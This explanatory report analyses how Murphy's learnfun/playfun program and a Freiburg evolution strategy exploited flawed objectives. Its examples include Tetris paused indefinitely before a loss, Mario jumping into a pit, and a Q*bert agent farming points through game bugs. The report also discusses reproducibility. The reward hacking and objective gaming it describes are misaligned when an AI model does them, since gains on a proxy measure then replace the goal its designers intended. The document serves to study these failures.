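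1. Playfun cuts the first ten frames off every future. These are the candidate moves. If some are duplicates, it adds random motifs to bring the number back up to 40.
2. It saves the state of the game, plays one candidate, and then plays each of the 40 shortened futures from the resulting position. It restores the saved state and does the same for the next candidate.
3. It compares the memory at the end of every trial with the memory at the start of the round, using the weighted orderings.
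4. It commits to the candidate with the best score and adds those ten frames to its output.
5. It replaces the worst futures, extends the others with more motifs, and begins again.

The "time travel" in the paper's title refers to the saving and restoring in step 2.

Murphy's program gives each candidate what he calls an optimistic score, based only on the futures in which the objectives go up. It also scores each future by adding up its results, good and bad, across all the candidates. Here is an invented example with two candidates and three futures.

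| Candidate | Future A | Future B | Future C | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run at the enemy | +8 | −5 | −5 | 8 |
| Stand still | +2 | +1 | +1 | 4 |
| Total for the future | +10 | −4 | −4 | |

Running ends badly in two futures out of three and is worse on average than standing still, but playfun still chooses it. This is reasonable because the game is deterministic and playfun has saved future A, so it can play that one and ignore the others. Murphy's earlier version added the worst result of some random futures to the best result of others. He came to think the worst result was irrelevant, because a player who has found a better sequence doesn't have to follow a bad one.

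After each round, playfun drops the five futures with the lowest totals and replaces seven other poor ones with altered copies of the best. To make a copy, it replaces the second half of the best future with new motifs. One time in seven, it also swaps left with right, up with down, A with B and start with select, which sometimes helps when the player's character should turn around. Over many rounds, the random futures become good ones. Playfun also raises the weight of a motif that seems to have brought progress and lowers the weight of one that seems to have set the game back, so its play can become less like that of the person in the recording.

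### Backtracking and the coin ledge

Murphy tuned all this on Super Mario Bros. and got stuck in world 1-2. The search sent Mario up to a ledge with four coins on it, because coins give points. The ledge is a dead end, and to go on Mario has to jump back down towards the enemies, which looks like a poor choice in the short run. Instead, he stayed on the ledge and jumped against the wall until time ran out. Murphy spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of processor time on this spot.

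Murphy added backtracking to get Mario off the ledge. Playfun periodically returns to a saved state, typically several hundred frames back, and looks for a better way to play the stretch since then. It tries random input, or it edits the old input by reversing parts of it, swapping opposite buttons, blanking out some of the presses or removing whole passages. A replacement's gains minus its losses, added up along the way, must be positive and at least as high as the old stretch's. The replacement must also end in a state that the objectives rank above the old ending. If no replacement qualifies, playfun keeps the old input.

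Backtracking didn't solve the problem. The last run before Murphy found the bug used 50 futures and extra backtracking, and took about a thousand hours of processor time. Mario took the coins, ran out of time, lost all his lives, started the game over and got stuck on the ledge again. Murphy then corrected the weights, and on the next attempt Mario jumped up for the coins, came down almost at once and finished the level.

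This is a before-and-after comparison with very few runs. Murphy says he had tried the corrected version on 1-2 about three times by publication, and that some older versions had also got past the ledge, probably by luck. But the corrected version succeeded on its first try, after weeks of work on the search had brought little improvement. He concluded that he had been improving the wrong half of the system, and that a simpler search might be enough if learnfun produced better objectives.

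### What the search costs

A rough calculation from Murphy's figures shows why playfun needs about an hour to produce 1,000 frames of output. To choose ten frames of play, each round tests 40 candidates against 40 futures, or 1,600 combinations. If the futures average around 425 frames, halfway between the shortest and the longest, a round requires 680,000 frames of emulation. At about half a millisecond per frame, one process would need nearly six minutes. Murphy divided the work among twelve processes, which increased the speed almost proportionally and cut a round to about half a minute. At that rate, 1,000 frames take about 47 minutes, not counting any backtracking.

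The program saves some of this work by storing the results of emulated frames and reusing them when the same input occurs again in the same state. The savings were disappointing at first, and Murphy spent some time making the storage more efficient before he discovered that, because of another bug, the program had never found a stored result.

### Where the method works and where it fails

Murphy developed his settings for Super Mario Bros., then ran every other game with the same settings and reported the first attempt. He also says the paper covers every game he tried. This makes the results more informative than a selection of highlights, although most games got only one run.

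Mario completes world 1-1 every time and 1-2 fairly reliably, but seldom gets far in 1-3. Playfun also found a bug in the game. Mario normally kills an enemy by landing on it, but the game checks only whether he is moving downwards when they touch. So he can "stomp" on an enemy above him if he has just passed the top of his jump, and playfun used the extra bounce to reach a platform. The game's designers surely didn't intend this, but it took Mario in the direction they and Murphy wanted him to go.

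After finally beating 1-2, Mario jumped straight into the first pit of 1-3. Murphy explains that this may have been the best future available, because dying there sets Mario back by only one screen, the learned objective doesn't include lives, and the other futures were probably making little progress. In *Wireheading :)*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that the jump is a good idea by the system's learned objective but a bad one by ours. The jump is closer than the bounce to what this report calls an exploit, though the faulty measure came from learnfun and not from the game.

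In Pac-Man, the score is a clear objective and there is no time limit. Playfun runs Pac-Man directly at ghosts that will turn away just in time, which it can find out by trying the move and seeing what happens. Twice, he slips in and out of a tiny gap between two ghosts. Yet he often fails to eat dots that are close by, and he dies on the first level with 13 dots left. By then he was so far from the remaining dots that none of the futures playfun tried reached them, so it had little basis for choosing a direction, and he ran into the ghosts.

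In The Karate Kid, the objective itself is flawed, because the aim in a fight is to reduce the opponent's health and learnfun can only track bytes that go up. The fighter throws punches when nobody is near, sometimes faces the wrong way and uses up his strongest kicks on the weakest opponents. He still reaches the final round of the tournament, further than Murphy had got in the recording. At one point he and the last opponent drop to zero health together, but the game awards ties to the opponent. Murphy suggested letting learnfun choose, for each byte, whether up or down counts as better. The drawback is that almost any short recording would then fit some ordering.

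The program played Hudson's Adventure Island well for several levels; like Mario, the game mostly involves running to the right. Color a Dinosaur, a colouring game, has no evident objective for a program or a person to find. Later in 2013, Murphy wrote in *Learnfun and Playfun*, the abstract of a conference talk, that the approach works on dozens of games without modification. He also promised some "hilariously bad" results, so "works" probably doesn't mean that it plays them all well.

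Programs with hand-written goals could get further. Patashu started a TASVideos forum thread titled *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher* to discuss the paper, and another member objected that an older program called BisqBot had made it several worlds into Super Mario Bros. Patashu replied that somebody had to tell BisqBot that moving right and collecting power-ups are good and that dying is bad. Learnfun has to infer all of this from a minute of play, in which the player may not have died at all.

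### Why waiting can look like progress

Many games store a count of elapsed frames and the current position in the music. Both rise whatever the player does. They also rose during the recording, so learnfun is likely to include them in its orderings.

It may seem that this should do no harm. If a clock adds the same amount to every candidate move, it can't favour one over another. That is true of an ordering with the clock at the front, as long as the clock doesn't run over and start again from zero. But a clock can also come at the end of a list, as in ⟨world, level, position, clock⟩. When Mario walks right, his position goes up and so does the ordering. When he walks left, the position goes down and takes the ordering with it. If he stands still, the first three locations tie and the clock decides, so the ordering goes up again. The simplest scoring rule that Murphy describes adds up the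 weights of the orderings that have risen, and under that rule standing still earns as much from this ordering as walking right. It also carries less risk of a fall. (Playfun's final rule may be finer than this, since Murphy doesn't spell out all its details.)

The effect can also build up over time. Playfun gives a motif more weight if the game seems to be progressing compared with memories from earlier in the run. When the objectives include a clock, the latest moment tends to look like the best so far. Murphy sometimes saw the weight of the motif "press no buttons" grow out of control until all 40 futures consisted of waiting. He dealt with this by setting upper and lower limits on the weights and keeping a few futures completely random.

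These precautions prevented the worst effects, but the objective still included clocks such as the frame counter and the music position. Murphy thought these were part of the reason Mario stayed on the coin ledge, along with a bug in the game that lets the screen scroll slightly while he goes nowhere. The game's own time limit didn't help because it counts down, and learnfun can't treat a falling number as a warning. The clocks also distort backtracking, because a shorter way of reaching the same position has a lower frame count and so scores worse than a longer one.

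On the forum, Patashu proposed that learnfun should gradually reduce the weight of anything that rises no matter what, but then noticed that some counters may stop while the player's character is dying. Those counters would be among the few signs of death in the memory, and learnfun couldn't learn this from a recording without any deaths.

In most games, waiting works only temporarily, because an enemy arrives or time runs out. But some of the recordings included the start button, which also pauses the game, so playfun could wait indefinitely in Bubble Bobble and Tetris.

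## Tetris: why playfun paused before losing

When Murphy ran playfun on the Nintendo version of Tetris, the program took several seconds to start a game because it kept opening the menu and returning to the title screen. Once the pieces began to fall, it placed them worse than a random player would and never completed a line. Its play looked a little like Tetris only when the stack was near the top. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, playfun paused the game and left it paused.

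Murphy suggests reasons for the bad stacking and for the brief improvement near the end, but for the pause he offers only a line from the film *WarGames*: "the only winning move is not to play". However, he does explain a similar pause in Bubble Bobble, and others have since analysed the code of Nintendo's Tetris in detail. Together these sources support a fairly specific explanation, though parts of it are still inference because Murphy published no record of the game's memory during the pause.

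### Where the Start button came from

Playfun could press Start only because Murphy did so in his recording. In Tetris, the player must press Start on the title screen and on each of two menus before play begins, and menus take up about the first fifth of Murphy's recording. Learnfun turned those presses into motifs along with the rest of his inputs.

Writing as Tom 7 (2013) in *Learnfun & Playfun*, a README from August 2013, Murphy later suggested dealing with pausing by editing the recording so that it contains only one frame of Start, at the very beginning. He added that if playfun pauses a lot, it probably has no idea what it's doing anyway, and that some people might consider the edit cheating. The edit would not have been enough for Tetris, because one press of Start doesn't get past the menus. A Linux port on GitHub has an option that copies the opening frames from the recording and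 begins the search after them. Its README calls this "obviously cheating", since the programs never learn to use the menus.

The option would allow a simple experiment. If the recording contains no presses of Start, playfun should play on and lose. The recording would also have to leave out Select, because playfun sometimes swaps the two buttons when it alters a future.

### Why the pieces piled up

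Murphy thought playfun might be stacking pieces hastily because placing a piece earns a few points, which would count as progress. In his graph of the learned objectives, some jump whenever a piece lands, which he took as a sign that they include the score.

The game's code makes that less certain. According to *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris*, an analysis of the code, and negative-seven's *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained*, a piece that completes no line earns points only if the player is holding Down when it locks into place. But other numbers go up with every piece. The game counts how often each of the seven shapes has appeared, as well as all the pieces since the console was last switched on, a value listed in Data Crystal's *Tetris (NES, Nintendo)/RAM map*. These counts could produce much the same jumps in Murphy's graph as the score would.

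Either way, playfun would benefit from holding Down. At the slowest speed, a piece moves down one row every 48 frames and needs more than 900 frames to cross an empty board, which is longer than any of playfun's futures. Holding Down cuts this to about 40 frames, so playfun can drop several pieces within a future that might otherwise end before the first one lands.

Clearing a line takes at least three pieces placed with some care, so random motifs rarely do it. Even when they do, the larger reward may make little difference. The simplest scoring rule Murphy describes depends only on whether an ordering has risen, not on how much, so one point for holding Down would count as much as the 1,200 points for clearing four lines at once.

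### Why pausing beat playing on

A game of Tetris ends when a piece locks in a position that overlaps blocks already on the board, which in practice happens when the piece has no room at the top and can't move clear. A trapped piece locks within a second even at the slowest speed, so most of playfun's futures would have run past the end of the game.

Murphy doesn't say which bytes made losing look bad, but there are some candidates in the code. After a loss, the game draws a curtain over the board by overwriting all 200 visible cells in memory. An empty cell holds 239 and a block holds 123, 124 or 125, but the curtain holds 79, so any ordering decided by one of those cells would decrease. If the future included pressing Start to begin a new game, the score would also return to zero.

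Pausing prevents all of this because the piece stops falling and the board and score don't change. An example with invented numbers shows how playfun's search could come to prefer it. Suppose Start is pressed once in ten of the 40 futures and never in the other 30. A future scores +1 if it ends with the game paused, because some counter has gone up in the meantime, and −6 if it ends in a loss. A move's optimistic score adds up only the good results.

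| State of the game after the next move | 30 futures without Start | 10 futures with one Start | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused | Stay paused, +1 each | Resume and lose, −6 each | 30 |
| Running | Lose, −6 each | Pause in time at best, +1 each | 10 at most |

When a loss is close, playfun gets a higher score by pressing Start to pause the game and then not pressing it again. The search also drops the futures with the lowest totals, which during a pause tend to be the ones that would resume play. Pausing is less advantageous earlier in the game because futures that keep playing can place more pieces and raise more of the objectives, which may be why playfun paused so late.

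Without the +1, pausing and losing would both score zero, so the scoring would not have favored pausing. If the scoring works as Murphy describes, some value in memory must have kept rising while the game was paused.

### Which counters keep running

Murphy's graph for Tetris includes objectives that climb smoothly through the whole recording, and he thought they were frame counters. He doesn't give their addresses, but a two-byte frame counter in the game's code is an obvious candidate. About 60 times a second, between video frames, the console interrupts the game to run a short routine. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* explains that this routine adds one to the counter, updates the random number that helps choose the pieces, and reads the controller.

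The routine almost certainly keeps running during a pause, because otherwise the game couldn't detect the player pressing Start to resume. Two players' tricks also suggest this. negative-seven describes pausing the game to release and re-press a direction button, which moves a piece sideways faster than normal play allows. In *Submission #7265*, trapmix21 (2021) shared an input recording of about 95 seconds that uses pauses to change which pieces appear. This makes sense if the random number keeps changing while the falling piece waits. The same routine also increments the frame counter. Anyone with the game and FCEUX can test this in a few minutes by pausing and watching the two bytes.

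Learnfun could easily have selected this counter as a measure of progress. If the counter were read high byte first, like a two-byte score, it would never fall during a recording of a few minutes and would get almost the maximum weight. The music position, which Murphy mentions for Bubble Bobble, is a less certain candidate in Tetris because a game can stop its music during a pause. The random number changes constantly, but it jumps around too much to look like progress.

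Nobody has shown that this counter was among the objectives in Murphy's run, or that it had enough weight to determine playfun's choice to pause. The objectives file that learnfun wrote for Tetris could show whether the counter was included. Murphy's paper lists memory locations for Mario in decimal. In decimal, the Tetris frame counter is at 177 and 178, the score at 83 to 85, and the count of all pieces at 26.

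Location 26 could even be evidence against the explanation. The game doesn't reset the count stored there between games, so an ordering based on it might keep rising after a loss if playfun started again. Such orderings would have favoured playing on, but the other orderings must have outweighed them.

### The pause in Bubble Bobble

In Bubble Bobble, the player controls a dinosaur called Bub, who traps monsters in bubbles and pops them. Playfun wasted Bub's early lives but played more carefully on the last one. When its position looked bad, it paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, then resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession.

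Murphy explains that pausing could help by giving playfun more time to search for a better future. Paused states probably look like modest progress, since the music position and similar values still advance. A pause of a thousand frames gives playfun a hundred rounds of search while the monsters stand still. Eventually a random change produced a future that looked better than staying paused, and playfun followed it.

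Playfun could have done the same in Tetris if it had found a good enough future, but there may not have been one. The game chooses each piece one turn ahead, so even a long pause can't change the piece that is about to appear. With the stack at the top and no line close to completion, perhaps no sequence of button presses would have kept the game going for long. Murphy doesn't report testing this.

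Backtracking probably wouldn't have helped either, because it typically goes back only several hundred frames. Once the pause had lasted longer than that, playfun would usually have returned to a moment when the game was already paused, long after the bad stacking. Murphy wanted a later version to keep going back farther until it found a good continuation.

He also disliked the pausing itself but didn't want to ban the Start button, since it had been useful in Bubble Bobble. He proposed letting playfun skip a turn, so that it could keep searching without adding frames to its output. In Bubble Bobble, this would give it the benefit of a pause without the wait on screen. In Tetris, it might have left the program searching indefinitely, with the recording ending just before the loss.

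### How long "forever" was

According to Tom Murphy, playfun runs until somebody stops it, saving its recording from time to time. So "forever" here means until Murphy ended the run, and he doesn't say how many frames the pause had lasted by then. He stopped the Bubble Bobble run partly because playfun was pausing so much and partly because the conference deadline was close.

Every ten frames, playfun chose again among possible futures of at most 800 frames, about 13 seconds. It never compared an endless pause with a loss, but repeating the same short-term choice can produce a pause of any length.

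The pause might not have lasted indefinitely. One of playfun's random futures could have led it to press Start again. The frame counter also goes back to zero after 65,536 frames, a little over 18 minutes of game time. An ordering based on it would then suddenly fall, and playfun would briefly score waiting as a loss of progress. At an hour of computing per thousand frames, playfun would need nearly three days to get that far, which is possible, since Murphy often ran it for many days.

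### The code and the missing files

Boing Boing's *Solving classic NES games computationally* (2013) linked to the paper, the source code and a video on 11 April, ten days after the date on the paper. The README in Tom 7's *TASBOT* (2013) is dated 10 April. It came with a version of the code that users had to edit to choose a game. By August, they could instead put the name of the game and the recording in a small configuration file.

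Murphy kept the code in a SourceForge repository under the GPL, a licence that lets others change and redistribute it. Several people copied it to GitHub. A mirror that paralin made on 2 February 2015 contains the August README and seems not to have changed since that day. The import by glennimoss has the April README, so it is probably closer to the code behind the paper's results. Murphy doesn't say exactly which version played Tetris.

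Most of what he published about the Tetris run itself is in the paper: a few paragraphs, the graph of the objectives and a picture of the board shortly before the pause. A full set of files would also include:

- Murphy's recording of himself playing
- the objectives file and the motifs file that learnfun made from it
- the input recording that playfun produced, with the pause at the end

The programs create or use all of these files during a normal run, so they must have existed in 2013. Neither README mentions a copy for Tetris, and none appears to be public elsewhere. The motifs file would show how often Start occurred in the recording, and the objectives file would show which counters learnfun had found.

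Without these files, the best remaining option is to run the programs on Tetris again. No one seems to have published such a run, although the Linux port shows that other people could get the software working. The port's README gives sample commands only for Mario. It says each second of play takes about five minutes to compute on an old two-core AMD processor. At that speed, a Tetris run of 3,000 frames would take a little over four hours. The original Windows version may be harder to compile, which Murphy called a nightmare. He also doubted that playfun still worked as a single process, so a new user would probably have to start several helper programs. The Linux README warns against doing this on an open network, because an attacker could exploit the helpers.

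A new run wouldn't repeat Murphy's exactly, because the motifs would come from a different person's play and both learnfun and playfun make random choices. Several runs from more than one recording would be much more informative than one. If playfun regularly paused near the top of the board, that would support the explanation here. If it usually lost, Murphy's run might have depended on his recording or on luck.

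The repository also contains scopefun, a tool that would help fill the gap in the paper. It takes an input recording and produces images of the game together with learnfun's objectives. Murphy used it for his second video. Running it on a new recording of the pause would show which objectives continued to rise.

### Doubts about an April Fools' paper

The paper appeared at a spoof conference on 1 April, so a reader could reasonably wonder whether Murphy made it all up. The copyright notice belongs to the "Regents of the Wikiplia Foundation", and the references include a paper by one Vargomax V. Vargomax. Murphy wrote that the work was real and that he mainly wanted to leave a careful record so that others could repeat and extend it. That statement is weak evidence on its own, since a hoax could include it too. His long accounts of his own bugs are more persuasive, and so is the Tetris result,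 which would be an odd thing to invent for a program that was supposed to look clever.

Murphy also presented the system later that year at Strange Loop, an ordinary software conference. A poster on the NESdev forum wrote that it does terribly at Tetris and surprisingly well at Bubble Bobble, but this seems to summarize Murphy's work, not report a separate test.

The source code is stronger evidence against the doubt than any of this. The Linux port's maintainer compiled it on a different operating system, reorganized parts of it and measured its speed, which nobody could do with a fake. This shows that playfun is a real program that produces playable recordings, though it doesn't confirm the Tetris run in particular.

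A video is weak evidence that playfun paused the game, because a person could stack pieces badly and press Start. It also doesn't show what happens in memory after the picture stops changing, which is the interesting part. With an input recording, a sceptic could replay the game up to the pause, read the counters, then press Start and take over. negative-seven notes that a piece which appears on top of other blocks can sometimes move clear of them, so a picture of a nearly full board doesn't prove that the game was lost. Trying every reasonable move from that position would show whether playfun paused at the last possible moment or while a person could still have saved the game.

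## Q*bert: how an evolution strategy found two scoring exploits

Murphy's account of the Tetris pause rests on a single run. Chrabaszcz and colleagues at the University of Freiburg played each of their finished Q\*bert policies 30 times. In the first version of their paper, they reported how often the more spectacular of two exploits failed. They also released code and videos. Their explanations are less settled, because they revised their descriptions of both exploits between the February 2018 preprint and the July 2018 conference version.

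### The rules of the game

Q\*bert is an orange creature that hops diagonally between the cubes of a pyramid. A cube changes colour when he lands on it, and the player completes a level by giving every cube the target colour. According to *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), the player starts the Atari game with three lives and loses one whenever Q\*bert touches a purple enemy. Green enemies undo his colour changes, but he can stop them by touching them.

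The relevant enemy is Coily, a purple snake that chases Q\*bert around the pyramid. In normal play, Q\*bert can escape by hopping onto a disc floating beside the pyramid, and Coily leaps after him and falls. Q\*bert should lose a life if he jumps off where there is no disc.

### From 798 games to one new policy

Chrabaszcz and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether a very basic evolution strategy from the 1970s could match a more elaborate one that OpenAI published in 2017. Their policy is a neural network with about 1.7 million parameters. It receives four recent screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, and chooses one joystick action for every four frames of the game. It always takes the action with the highest output, so its choices involve no chance.

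Training starts from random parameters θ. After each round of 798 noisy variants, the algorithm moves θ towards the weighted average of the best μ, called the parents. The weight of the parent in place *i* is

wᵢ = (log(μ + 0.5) − log i) / S

where S is the sum of the top line over all the parents, so that the weights add up to 1. With three parents, the top lines are log 3.5 − log 1 = 1.253, log 3.5 − log 2 = 0.560 and log 3.5 − log 3 = 0.154. They add up to 1.967, and dividing by that gives weights of about 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08.

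Suppose the noise for one parameter was +1 in the best variant, −0.5 in the second and +2 in the third. The weighted sum is 0.64 − 0.14 + 0.16, or about 0.65. The algorithm multiplies this sum by the step size σ. *An Evolution Strategy with Progressive Episode Lengths for Playing Games*, a follow-up from Freiburg by Fuks, Awad and colleagues, gives σ as 0.01, so the parameter would rise by 0.0065. The algorithm does the same for the other 1.7 million parameters. With 50 parents, the number the group settled on, the best variant gets about 8 percent of the weight and the top ten together get half.

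### Why one lucky game can lead the ranking

Each variant plays only one game per round, and the algorithm never replays a good result to check whether the score is repeatable. Suppose one variant scores 16,000 from every starting position, while another usually scores 4,000 but triggers a million-point bug from one position in 30. If the second variant starts from that position, it ranks first. *Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux, 2018) used a different evolution strategy and tested every variant five times to reduce this noise.

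The ranking limits the damage from a fluke. Only the order counts, so a variant that finishes first by 900,000 points gets the same 8 percent of the weight as one that finishes first by 25. If its success had more to do with the starting position than with its noise, it pushes θ in no particularly useful direction. But if one variant in a hundred triggers the bug, about eight will do so each round, and the top eight places together carry 44 percent of the weight. Whatever those variants have in common will then start to shape the policy.

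This may also help to explain why the finished policy was unreliable. It triggered the bug in 8 of its 30 test games. If the variants around it did so equally often, more than 200 of the 798 would have hit the bug in each round, far more than the 50 places available for parents. A variant that hit it every time would be about four times as likely to be in that group, but once there it would get no further credit for being consistent. The pressure to become reliable would be fairly weak. (Training may also just have ended too soon.)

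### How the group trained and tested its policies

Each training run used 400 processors for ten hours. One processor tested the current policy and the other 399 played two variants each, which is where the number 798 comes from. The paper labels these results "5 hours" because 800 processors would have needed only about half the time.

The group trained on eight Atari games. It tried six values for the number of parents, from 10 to 400, with three runs per game for each value, so Q\*bert had 18 runs of the basic algorithm.

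Several of the Freiburg group's choices made it easier for agents to benefit from an exploit. One was to use the full score, whereas many RL experiments clip the reward so that a large gain counts no more than a small one. The group noticed that its agents concentrated on high-value events, sometimes neglecting the game's main objective. In Space Invaders, the best policy hit the mothership every time it appeared. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where new enemies appear and eliminated them for points.

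A game also continued after the agent lost a life, so that the algorithm could learn strategies that span several lives. Each game was limited to 25,000 steps, which is 100,000 frames, or nearly 28 minutes of play, if a step means one decision. OpenAI had adjusted its limit during training, but the Freiburg group kept the same one throughout. In the conference version, Chrabaszcz and colleagues note that the fixed limit steered the search from the beginning towards policies that do well in long games. An agent needs a long game to benefit from farming points.

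Every game started with up to 30 idle steps, called a no-op start. After training, the group played each final policy 30 times from such starts.

### The two exploits

In one of the Q\*bert videos, the agent gathers some points and then stops working on the level. It waits until Coily is right next to it, then jumps off the pyramid. Coily follows and dies, the agent receives the points for killing it, and play resumes. The agent does this over and over.

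In the other exploit, the agent completes the first level and then hops from cube to cube in a way that seemed random to the group. The cubes flash and the score climbs rapidly, but the game doesn't advance to the second level. The score reaches nearly a million by the time limit, an average of about 600 points a second over 28 minutes.

By the preprint's count, however, 22 of the policy's 30 test games ended with a low score.

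### What the averages conceal

After the longer training, the three Q\*bert policies with 50 parents had these results:

| Mean of 30 games | Spread | Scores that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 263,242 | 433,050 | 8 games near 970,000 and 22 at a few thousand |
| 16,673 | 6 | 28 games at 16,675 and 2 at 16,650 |
| 5,137 | 4,094 | Many possible mixtures |

The last column is a reconstruction, since the group published only the means and the spreads (apparently standard deviations). For the first policy, if eight games scored 970,000 and the other 22 scored 6,200, the mean would be 263,213, which is 29 points below the reported one. The standard deviation would be about 433,500, also very close to the reported spread. That calculation divides by 29, as is usual for a sample of 30. If the group divided by 30, the best fit is eight scores of 981,000 and 22 of 2,100.

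If the scores fell into two tight groups, the table supports the preprint's count of eight high-scoring games. Seven such games would each have needed more than a million points, and nine would have required the low scores to be negative.

The top average is also far from a typical score. The policy that averaged 263,242 scored a few thousand points in nearly three out of four games, well below the second policy's steady 16,675.

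This also affects the paper's main comparison. The group compared its best policy with the best one from its own version of OpenAI's algorithm, which scored 12,775 in all 30 games, and marked the Freiburg policy as significantly better. But it used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks and ignores the size of the gaps. If nearly all of the 22 low games scored below 12,775, the Freiburg policy lost most of the pairwise comparisons, and the significant difference seems to favor the OpenAI algorithm's policy. The group counts this result among its algorithm's nine wins in 24 comparisons.

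The group also saved the policies after about two hours of actual training. At that point the three runs averaged 8,000, 6,625 and 5,850, with no variation between test games, so none of them was yet using the flashing-cube bug. The run that finished at 5,137 must have got worse with further training, because none had been below 5,850.

Those identical scores point to a weakness in the testing. The paper reports a spread for twelve Q\*bert results, across both algorithms and both training times, and nine of those spreads are zero. Idle steps at the start often made no difference to the score in this game, so 30 test games could contain as little information as one, although the idle steps clearly did matter for the policy that found the bug.

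### What changed between February and July

| | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Luring Coily off the pyramid | An interesting strategy | A known bug |
| Effect on lives | The agent loses a life and earns another | The game doesn't count a lost life |
| Flashing cubes | A bug in the game | A previously unknown bug |
| Reliability | Low scores in 22 of 30 games | No count |
| Size of the gain | Close to 1 million points | No figure in the text |
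| Original console | No mention | A report that the bug works there |

In the preprint, the agent gives up a life to kill Coily, an enemy, and the kill earns enough points for a new life. To repeat this forever, the agent would have to earn enough points in each cycle for an extra life. In a hypothetical game that awards 500 points per kill and an extra life every 5,000 points, the agent would lose ten lives for each one it gained.

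The conference version describes a fault in the game instead of the trade. For an unknown reason, it says, the game doesn't deduct a life when the agent and Coily jump off together. Atari Compendium, a reference site for Atari games, also lists this glitch as similar to an older one. Anyone can check this against the lives shown on screen in the video, if the picture is clear enough.

The correction changes what the behaviour illustrates, because if the agent never loses a life, it isn't sacrificing anything and didn't need to learn a strategy that spans several lives. An algorithm whose training games ended at the first lost life might have found the same trick, as long as its software relied on the game's own count of lives.

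The group also described the second exploit slightly differently in the preprint and the conference version. In the preprint, the random-looking hops come after the first level. In the conference version, the agent finds a sequence of actions that completes the level but doesn't lead to the next one, and a caption mentions solving it "in a specific sequence". Neither version identifies the cause, but Atari Compendium connects the bug to a slight pause before the first jump after the level. The group added that someone had since reproduced the bug on the original console, which is good evidence that the bug is in the game and not the emulator.

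It is less clear why the 22-of-30 figure is missing from the conference version. That version keeps a general warning that the same network can get very different scores from different starts, and readers can still work out the figure from the table with some effort. But someone who reads only the description of the exploit could easily conclude that the policy finds the bug every time it plays.

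### The code and the saved policy

Chrabaszcz and colleagues put their training code on GitHub. The account liorfuks, whose name matches that of the first author of the Freiburg follow-up, has a copy of the README in *meta_pop*. According to the README, the code is based on starter code from OpenAI. The README's instructions for Q\*bert are to run the script viz.py, which plays the policy that finds the bug, and to keep rerunning it until the bug appears. The bug appeared in 8 of 30 runs according to the README, which agrees with the preprint.

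Those instructions make sense only if the release included the trained weights. If the weights are still available, an outsider can test the exploit without repeating the training, which would take 4,000 processor-hours and might not find the bug again. With a success rate of 8 in 30, ten attempts would give about a 95 percent chance of seeing the exploit at least once.

A more systematic test would be almost as easy. The network makes no random choices and the emulator is deterministic, so the number of idle steps at the start may be the only thing that varies between games. An outsider could run the policy once for each number from 0 to 30 and note which ones trigger the bug. They could then save the inputs from a successful game so that others could replay it without the network. The README doesn't mention such a recording.

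The weights alone may not be enough. The network uses virtual batch normalization, which rescales its internal signals by comparison with a fixed set of game screens. The program collected these 128 screens by playing at random at the start of each training run. A different set would change the network's outputs slightly, and a policy that already misses the bug after a few extra idle steps might then miss it altogether. A complete release also needs either those screens or the values calculated from them.

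The README specifies "Atari library version 0.9.1" and links to the Atari page of OpenAI's Gym, a toolkit for RL experiments, so the number probably refers to a version of Gym. The README doesn't identify the copy of the game, which could matter if other copies differ in their code or timing. A checksum of the game file would have identified the copy.

In *The Pong tutorial*, a GitHub issue about another project, octopusinvitro (2022) noted that OpenAI had deprecated its Atari package, atari-py, in September 2021 and that ale-py had replaced it. The tutorial still worked with the older versions of Gym and atari-py that it specified. Using older versions might also work for the Freiburg code, but there seems to be no public report of anyone running it recently. Anyone who moves the code to ale-py should check that sticky actions are off, because a repeated action could spoil the timing.

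### The videos and their shortened links

The preprint gives full YouTube addresses for three videos, one for each Q\*bert exploit and one showing play from all eight games. The README labels the third video "cherry picked solutions", a warning that the paper doesn't include. The README also links to a video in which the same Q\*bert policy fails to trigger the bug. Researchers rarely publish footage of a failure alongside the success, and this video makes the 22 low scores harder to overlook.

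The group used shortened goo.gl addresses in the conference version for these three videos and for a fourth, of the bug on the original console. Google announced in *We're updating our plans for goo.gl links* (2025) that links with no activity in late 2024 would stop working after 25 August 2025 and that it would preserve the others. The paper's four links should therefore still work if people were using them in late 2024.

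This hardly matters for three of the videos, because the preprint gives their full addresses. It doesn't give one for the console video, which the group didn't yet know of when the preprint came out. If the conference paper's link to that video stopped working, a reader would have to search for it.

### Reruns and later agents

The closest thing to a repeat of the training came from Freiburg itself in 2019. Fuks and colleagues tested whether an evolution strategy learns faster if it starts with short games and gradually lengthens them. For comparison, they ran the basic algorithm five times on each of nine games. These included every game from the original eight except Q\*bert, and they give no reason for leaving it out.

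Their results suggest that the algorithm works much as Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported. In Space Invaders, for example, the five runs averaged 2,031 points after ten hours, compared with 1,840 for the original three. Frank Hutter is an author of both papers, so this isn't an independent test. The results also provide no evidence about either exploit. Fuks and colleagues thought the learned policies often looked poor to a human observer. An agent could score well in Pong and still fail to hit easy balls reliably. They linked this to brittle performance.

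Cuccu and colleagues scored 1,250 on Q\*bert with a network of only six neurons. They stopped every game after 1,000 frames, about 17 seconds. That left little time to finish the first level and then collect many points from flashing cubes, so their result is almost no evidence of how easy the bug is to find.

It is unclear whether any later agent has hit the same bug, and average scores are a poor way to tell. One game at 970,000 adds about 9,700 points to the mean of 100 games, so an agent with an average of 15,000 might be a consistent player or a weaker one that hit the bug once. The individual scores would show the difference, as would a median well below the mean.

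A very successful exploit could also go unnoticed if the score resets. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes games, including Video Pinball and Defender, in which the score goes back to zero at a million and the emulator gives the agent a reward of minus one million. If Q\*bert does the same, an agent that kept the cubes flashing for longer than the Freiburg time limit could end up with an unremarkable total.

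Sticky actions probably make the bug less common in newer experiments, because they would disrupt many precisely timed sequences. A policy might still learn to trigger the bug, especially if the timing doesn't have to be exact.

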